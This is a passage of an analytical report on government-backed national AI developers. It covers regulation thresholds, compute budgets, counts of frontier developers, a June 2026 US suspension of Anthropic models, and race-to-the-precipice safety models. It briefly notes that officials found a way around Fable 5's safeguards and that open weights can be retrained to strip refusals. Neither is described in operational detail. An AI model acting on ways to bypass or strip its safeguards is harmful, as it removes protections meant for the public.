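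The governments lost the main point when negotiators agreed on 8 December 2023 to binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But they won some concessions. Developers who publish their weights are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers can also show that they comply by following a code of practice written with their participation. The threshold also left out every European model at the end of 2023, when probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini Ultra were above it.

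Germany's lobbying did little for its champion. Nine months after the agreement, Aleph Alpha stopped presenting itself as a builder of large models, so the government had used its influence to protect the company from duties it would never have had. Critics in the European Parliament had heard for months that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American companies, so French lobbying also lost credibility in February 2024, when Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft.

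### What the European rules require of Mistral

The EU published the code of practice in July 2025. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, from assessment before release to monitoring afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A statement on the same site gives OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it was meant for. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists the four risks that developers must always manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also send a report on each such model to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release it.

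Large 4 may be big enough to fall under these duties. Mistral reports that it has 49 billion active weights. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, training would reach the limit of 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens. Upstage and Sarvam trained their largest recent models on about 12 trillion tokens. Training Large 4 on that many would reach about a third of the limit.

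Mistral's hardware use suggests a higher figure. The run took about 5.8 million chip-hours, and a Blackwell chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At a third of that speed, the run would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. It stayed below the limit only if the chips averaged less than about a fifth of their peak speed. Large 2 may have crossed the limit as early as 2024. All of its 123 billion weights are active for every token, so training on 14 trillion tokens would have been enough. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

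If Large 4 is over the limit, Mistral must have assessed how much it could help an attacker. Mistral promotes the model's cyber skills as a benefit. It released the weights under the slogan "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders", and *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the claim that it leads open models in cyber defence. But a model that can find flaws for a company to fix can also find them for an attacker. The AI Office doesn't have to publish the reports it gets, so the lack of a public assessment wouldn't show that Mistral had broken the code, but it does leave the French public unable to tell whether Mistral kept its commitment.

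### Rules in Korea, Japan, India and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the ministry dropped Naver from its contest. Developers whose training runs reach 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor it for accidents. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Training Upstage's Solar Open 2 took about a ninetieth of that many operations. A contestant that used all 1,000 of its borrowed chips on one run for six months, at a third of their peak speed, would reach only about 13 percent of the threshold. Fines can't exceed 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

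Under the new frontier programme, a developer with 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than five months, even if the chips were no faster than those in the contest. The Korean government may therefore partly own the first Korean company to come under the strictest part of the law.

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, has no fines. The government can investigate and advise companies, which have a duty to cooperate. The industry and communications ministries wrote detailed voluntary guidelines for businesses in 2024. India chose guidelines over a new law in November 2025 and put its AI Safety Institute inside the IndiaAI Mission, the programme that also pays for the models. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. Cohere had signed a voluntary Canadian code for generative AI, so apart from the terms of the investment, its promises to Ottawa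 are still mostly voluntary.

| Country | Sovereignty conditions | Safety commitments | Published evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,000 jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing by 2030; Canadian incorporation and headquarters | Continued work with the safety institute; Seoul commitments; EU code | Cohere's framework; progress reports promised |
| France | In contracts, mostly unpublished | Seoul commitments; EU code | No framework from Mistral by June 2026 |
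| Germany | Jobs, research and investment in Germany, through a one-euro stake | EU code | None yet |
| United Arab Emirates | American security and reporting rules for chips; fewer ties with China | Seoul commitments | Framework from G42, none on METR's list from the Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Training from scratch | Seoul commitments (Naver only); AI Basic Act above 10²⁶ operations | Naver's framework; Upstage's training logs, shown to outside engineers |
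| Japan | Yearly review of a single national consortium | Voluntary guidelines | Noetra has no model yet |
| India | Subsidised chips for approved work only | Voluntary guidelines | Ministry statement that Sarvam didn't misuse support |

### Does a state go easier on a developer it owns?

Critics of national champions argue that a government with a stake in a developer will regulate it less strictly. This is true only if the state gains when the developer does well, safety rules hold the developer back, officials who want it to succeed can influence its regulators, and nobody outside the government makes up for the regulators' leniency.

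The state's gain is more political than financial. Canada will own about 4 percent of Cohere, and if the company lost a tenth of its value, the treasury would lose at most C$160 million. But Prime Minister Carney has said that "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed", so it would be politically awkward for him to announce that a regulator had stopped its newest model.

Safety rules burden small developers more, because testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon costs about the same for a company with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $100 billion. So far the rules have cost the champions very little, since most of their models are below the thresholds, and governments have no reason to relax the rules for those models. The argument about safety rules will matter more if public money makes the champions bigger.

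The claim about influence has the best support. In South Korea the science ministry runs the contest, plans the frontier programme and enforces the AI Basic Act. Japan's industry ministry pays for Noetra and helped write the guidelines, and in India one ministry funds the developers and judges complaints about them. The 2023 episode shows that such influence affected legislation and that it doesn't depend on ownership. Germany had no shares in Aleph Alpha when it fought for looser rules, and France's stake in Mistral was a few percent at most. A government that has publicly chosen a champion has a reason to protect it even if it holds no shares, so the argument should be about state backing in general.

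Outside authorities make up for some of this. In the EU, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so France can't excuse Mistral on its own. The Commission is not fully independent of Mistral, though, because it helps finance the privately managed fund that co-led the company's latest funding round. The US government supervises the UAE's chips for its own reasons. Canada, India, Japan and South Korea have no comparable outside authority over their champions, except when those companies sell in Europe.

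Defenders of public ownership reply that a government that owns shares in a company can ask for test results, put a director on the board and learn about a dangerous model before the public does. In countries with no binding law, the government may have no other way to get this information.

A government that owns a stake in a developer could ask for safety information, but there is little evidence that these governments have. Canada's named reporting topics are jobs and investment, and Germany's special rights concern sovereignty. Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute outright and can inspect anything there, yet the institute had no safety framework on METR's list. The government may know a great deal about the institute's models, but no one else benefits from that knowledge. Regulators can also get information without owning shares, since the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand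 documents from a developer and test a general-purpose model itself.

South Korea offers the best evidence that state backing can make a company more transparent. Upstage opened its training logs to outside engineers because its place in the government's contest was at stake. The government could have used the same leverage to find out how easily the models help with a cyberattack.

### Weights that nobody can recall

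Most safety commitments assume that a developer can withdraw a model after release. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic could comply because the model ran on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights, the order would not have stopped other people from running their own copies.

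Mistral, the UAE's laboratories, the Korean contestants and Sarvam all publish weights, partly for sovereignty. Nolan reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models. But nobody can cut off a criminal who has downloaded it either. Users can also retrain open weights to remove refusals, so developers can't rely on safeguards trained into the model. If these champions promise to limit a model's dangers, they therefore have to do so before release.

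The immediate risk is modest because the champions are behind. An attacker looking for the best free hacking tool would choose a Chinese model over Large 4, so withholding Large 4 would have protected hardly anyone. A strict rule that applied only to champions would have lost them customers for little gain in safety.

This defence weakens as a champion's models improve, which is the purpose of the funding. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. If Mistral stayed sixteen months behind, as it was in April, it would publish a model of that strength around August 2027. Open models have been only six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, so a Chinese developer would probably publish one first. By then companies may also have used similar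 models to repair many of the flaws. But a government that relies on both developments would depend on a foreign company's release decisions and other people's software updates, even though it paid for a national model to avoid depending on others.

Governments could ask for a test by an outside body before a champion publishes its model's weights, and pay the next instalment only after seeing the results. Canada has staged payments but no such test. South Korea could still include one, because it hasn't yet chosen who will receive the frontier programme's money.

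## How many frontier developers there will be

Seven governments are paying for national models, but that doesn't mean the world will gain seven frontier developers. Even the current number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as one.

### Counting them in December 2026

A developer falls further behind the frontier every month until it releases a better model, so how far its latest model trailed at release doesn't measure how far behind it is now. The useful test for counting frontier developers on a given day is whether a developer's best model matches the world's best from six months or a year earlier.

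Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have each held or shared first place on the Intelligence Index since September. The list can change quickly. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among laboratories, behind Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Moonshot and Z.ai, and by 28 October it was first.

Comparing against the models available six months earlier adds Meta. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 in September, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten every model available in early June. SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai are borderline. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 in July. The first model to score that high was Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, so on 5 December Kimi K3 passed the six-month test by four days. Kimi K3 fails on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached its score by March.

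A year ago, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI with 153.4 points. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came within a quarter of a point of that score in May 2026, and Alibaba has since released a newer model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored only 149.7 points in April, but DeepSeek has also updated it.

| Test, on 5 December 2026 | Developers | Number | Champions that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has led the Intelligence Index since September | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 | None |
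| Within six months | Also Meta, and on the line SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai | 4 to 7 | None |
| Within a year | Also Alibaba and perhaps DeepSeek | 8 or 9, plus any champions | Perhaps Motif or Mistral |

Motif 3 scored 47 on a version of the index where GPT-5.4 had 51 in March, so Motif is at least nine months behind. It is within a year of the frontier only if no model had reached 47 by early December 2025. South Korea dropped Motif from its contest in August, so one of the two champions that might count as frontier developers no longer has its government's backing. Mistral Large 4 was scored on a newer version of the index, so its lag is hard to estimate. No champion from Germany, Canada, the UAE, Japan or India has a published score that would put it within a year of the frontier.

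The number of frontier developers depends on how they are counted. Stanford HAI (2026) found four companies within 25 points of each other in March on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 points in July, up from two in early June. More developers pass a fixed threshold over time, so that increase doesn't prove that rivals were catching up. The top three models came from three laboratories and were within three points of each other, which is better evidence of catching up.

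Five companies count as frontier developers by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had about 615,000. Japan's national champion, Noetra, plans to have 27,500 newer chips in 2028. Even if each did the work of ten H100s, Noetra would have less than half the computing power SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

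### The cost of staying in

A simple condition describes whether a developer can stay competitive:

B ≥ C × gᵗ

B is the developer's yearly budget, C is today's yearly cost of producing competitive models (including experiments), g is the factor by which that cost grows each year, and t is the number of years from now.

The best-known estimate of g is out of date. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. Companies' total spending on compute has grown at similar rates, by a factor of 3 a year at OpenAI and 4 at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

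Noetra is a good example because its public budget is fixed, at about $1.2 billion a year for five years. It aims only to match the open models that Japanese companies already use, so its C is what a maker of such models spends. Z.ai was spending about $370 million a year on research compute in the first half of 2025. Noetra's budget is 3.3 times that, but the margin will shrink as the cost grows.

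| g | Time until the cost exceeds $1.2 billion | Cost in spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 months, to about May 2026 | $3.3 billion |
| 4 | 10 months, to about February 2026 | $5.9 billion |

In both cases the margin had disappeared before Japan chose Noetra in June 2026. Doubling the budget would make the margin last only six months longer if g is 4, and less than eight months longer if g is 3.

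The condition is too pessimistic, mainly because it ignores how much cheaper it becomes to repeat what someone else has done. The yearly growth in training cost, g, already accounts for better chips. Training compute grows fivefold a year while a dollar buys 49 percent more computing, so cost should grow by a factor of about 5/1.49, or 3.4, which is close to the measured rate. But a follower content to stay a year behind only has to match the computing the leader used last year, at this year's prices. That takes 1/(1.49 × g) of the leader's current budget, or between a sixth and a quarter.

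A champion with a fixed budget therefore keeps improving but falls further behind the frontier. The cost of staying a given number of years behind rises by a factor of g each year, and each extra year of lag cuts that cost by a factor of 1.49 × g. The lag grows by ln g / ln(1.49 × g) years every year, or about nine months for either value of g.

Even this overstates how much a follower has to spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai would have spent at its early-2025 rate. By the same arithmetic, Z.ai should have been 16 to 19 months behind, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Published methods, distillation and good engineering probably account for the difference, and a national champion could use most of them too.

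The condition also treats B as fixed, but a company with customers can raise its budget as it grows. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, by Epoch AI's count, while Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha earn about a hundredth. The Chinese followers therefore have a better chance of keeping up with g than any of the champions.

g also cannot stay at 3 or 4 for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year,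 almost 1 percent of world output.

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If g fell to the same rate, a factor of 1.7 a year, Noetra's margin would last 27 months instead of 10 to 13. Such a slowdown would help the champions more than any budget increase their governments are discussing.

### Will governments add to the list?

The argument that governments will create new frontier developers depends on the assumptions that governments will spend enough, that they can buy the chips, that money is enough to build a frontier model, and that they won't settle for access to someone else's model.

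Governments have been willing to fund language models, but mostly not at the frontier. South Korea is the only one of the seven with a large budget for a general model near the leaders, and even its target is now the best Chinese models. Its National Assembly has approved 4.6 trillion won for 2027. If costs triple or quadruple, keeping the same position would take 14 to 18 trillion won in 2028, about half the science ministry's 2027 budget. The actual increase could be smaller because much of the first year's money buys chips that can be used in later years, but no parliament has yet approved a comparable increase.

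The champions can buy the chips they have planned for. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, about 30 times as many as Noetra ordered from Nvidia. Buying enough to compete with the leading developers would be harder. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data centres from SpaceXAI. A gigawatt of capacity costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The UAE is building a gigawatt, but with OpenAI as a partner.

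A great deal of money does seem to be enough to bring a latecomer close to the frontier. The best evidence is Meta, which spent heavily after the disappointing Llama 4. A year later its Muse Spark scored 154.6 on the ECI, about four months after the first model to do so, and by September Meta was the third-ranked laboratory. But Meta had the equivalent of about a million H100s, and it still hasn't taken the lead. SpaceXAI, which has the fifth-largest supply of compute, now rents some of it to Anthropic and Google, and Mistral is also renting out its own.

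The assumption about access is the weakest, judging by what governments and their champions have done. Germany supported the sale of its champion, Abu Dhabi put most of its money into American companies, Mistral and Sarvam host Chinese models, and India has asked Washington to guarantee access to American ones. These are sensible choices for a country that doubts it can build models as good, but none of them changes the number of frontier developers.

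### The June 2026 cut-off

The best evidence on the other side is the US government's restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

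According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but objected that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models.

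The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch".

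Supporters of national champions see the episode as proof that one department can cut off every foreign customer in an afternoon. But the damage was limited, because Anthropic's other models kept working. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56 on the Intelligence Index to Fable 5's 60, so for most purposes a foreign ministry had to use a slightly weaker model for 18 days. None of the seven countries had a model that could have replaced even Opus 4.8. American customers also lost the two models.

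A broader order could do much more harm, and an average score may hide the capabilities that matter most. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws, so the models a government is most likely to restrict are also the ones with the fewest substitutes. That is a reason for a country to want its own model at the frontier, and a champion sixteen months behind doesn't meet that need.

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, went further in September, writing that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it "could become far wider than it is today", as Nam reported. He could be right if the leading companies use their best models to build better ones. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use was doubling roughly every month. If outsiders get weaker tools, or get them later, they will fall behind faster. A wider gap would give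 countries more reason to build a national model, but the same process would raise the cost of entry and make success less likely.

A reasonable forecast for the end of 2027 is two to four developers at the very top and five to eight within six months of the top, all of them American or Chinese. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that a champion from one of the seven countries joins the second group by then, and South Korea accounts for most of that chance. These forecasts are judgements. Epoch AI has projected how many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2030, but one company can release many models, so those projections don't determine how many developers there will be.

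### One laboratory for several countries

Governments could also pool their money. Under the entry condition, n countries with equal budgets gain ln n / ln g years, so seven would gain 17 to 21 months. But South Korea and Japan account for more than four-fifths of what the seven will spend in 2027, so they would pay for most of a joint laboratory that all seven want to control. Even combined, the seven budgets are less than half of what Anthropic probably spends on research compute.

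Europeans have discussed pooling national AI efforts the longest. CLAIRE, a network of AI researchers, has argued since 2018 for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund together. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed design in 2025 that would cost tens of billions of euros. A European CERN for AI would add one frontier developer to those that already exist. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis made a more radical proposal in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI.

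The EU's own plans have mostly been for computing sites. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for several AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One site would cost about $28 billion at the price per chip that South Korea has budgeted, so the plan relies on private money. The EU has also set up 19 smaller "AI factories" around its supercomputers, spread over many member states. Its joint language model project, OpenEuroLLM, started with about €37 million, split among roughly 20 companies, universities and computing centres. Spreading the money keeps member states satisfied, but building a frontier model requires most of the chips to be in one place and used by one team.

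CERN is an imperfect precedent because its members share discoveries that nobody can sell. A leading model is worth a lot of money and has military uses, so countries building one together would have to agree on who may run it, who may publish its weights and who can stop a release. Each would want a guarantee that the host country could never do what Washington did in June.

Existing national champions make it harder for countries to agree on a joint model. France would be paying for a competitor to Mistral, and Canada has just tied Cohere to a Canadian headquarters. Countries also have different priorities, such as robots in Japan and Indian languages in India. Governments built Airbus by giving each country part of the aircraft to make, but a few hundred people at one site can train a language model, which leaves little manufacturing to share out. Quaero, the Franco-German search engine,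 had only two main partners, and one left within two years.

Countries have pooled resources on a smaller scale, through companies. Two governments back Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and the Scaleup Europe Fund invests European money in Mistral. A joint laboratory would become more likely if a restriction like the one in June lasted for months.

### What the number changes for safety

In an influential model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), more developers can mean less caution. The model has n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability affects the outcome much more than skimping on safety. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 −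 s. Each team has enmity e towards the others, so it values its own success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But its AI is also riskier by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so

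s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and safety falls.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where all teams know each other's capabilities. The table shows the probability of disaster calculated from their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
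|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams make disaster more likely in most of these cases. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

The last row is closest to the real industry, because companies release their models and independent indices score them. In that case the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, so a larger lead allows more caution. Adding teams is dangerous here because it makes a close second more likely.

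But the model assumes that every newcomer has the same range of possible capabilities as the incumbents, which isn't true of national champions. A developer sixteen months behind doesn't change the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The model therefore implies that seven such champions would add almost nothing to the danger, while one that came close to the lead could add a lot.

The model makes other doubtful assumptions. It has one race with one winner, whereas the lead has changed hands several times in 2026, and companies that lose it keep selling. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that safety is purely a disadvantage to developers, although customers and regulators sometimes reward it. Some later work relaxes these assumptions without reversing the result. *To regulate or not* (2019) models development as a series of steps and finds that a larger group is more likely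 to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

Two newer studies suggest that incentives matter at least as much as numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that would all suffer from the same catastrophe. In its scenario with three frontier companies, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, against about 40 percent if a government caps the risk each company may take. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest first closes most of the gap between laboratories that race and laboratories that coordinate. In this model, three companies are enough for a dangerous race if the prize for being first is large.

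In the other study, an experiment titled *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option, which was faster and paid better, even at the study's highest level of private risk, 0.9. If companies behave like the participants, a champion that is behind and answers to an impatient minister has a strong reason to skip tests. But the setting was artificial, and companies have lawyers, customers and reputations that could make them more cautious.

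Governments can also affect enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the idea that a company's victory is less bad for everyone else if the company has pledged to share extreme profits. A joint laboratory would similarly reduce enmity among its members, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A champion policy could increase enmity if ministers come to treat a foreign company's success as a national defeat.

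The argument for more developers is that a small number would have too much power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could seize control of a state, because they would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. The three leading developers are all American, and the June order shows that one government can decide who uses their models. If another country had a comparable model, neither the companies nor the US government would have that power alone.

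A champion a year behind the frontier provides only part of this protection. It can keep a country's hospitals and ministries running during a cut-off, but it can't match the newest models in a cyberattack or a negotiation. State backing also carries a risk, since a government that controls a developer could misuse it at home. In the UAE, for example, the national security adviser controls G42. If more countries had strong AI, power would be spread among more states, but it could still be concentrated within each of them.

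The two worries point to opposite conclusions about a champion that reaches the frontier, and neither matters much for one that doesn't. Both worries depend mostly on how many developers are within a few months of the lead. Each new country in that group would also add a government that has to agree before any common safety rule could work.

### Developers a year behind

Trailing developers can still affect the race indirectly, for example by cutting prices. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at roughly half the cost per task, and Artificial Analysis found that the price of near-frontier performance fell by a factor of two to three in eight days. Price cuts like these reduce the leaders' income and push them to release something better. But these cuts came from developers within a few months of the leaders. A champion a year behind competes mainly with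 the leaders' older and cheaper models.

Open weights matter more. They help other developers catch up, as DeepSeek and Kimi models helped MBZUAI's institute, and so increase the number of developers within six months or a year of the leader. They also spread dangerous capabilities, and the weights cannot be recalled once released.

For now the champions add little to either effect, because the Chinese open models are stronger than theirs. Chinese companies could change that by keeping their best weights private or by restricting them further, as Moonshot has begun to do with its licence for Kimi K3. Mistral Large 4 or a Korean model might then be the strongest open model in the world. Its developer would still be a year behind the frontier, but its decision to publish would determine how strong a model anyone, including criminals, could download.
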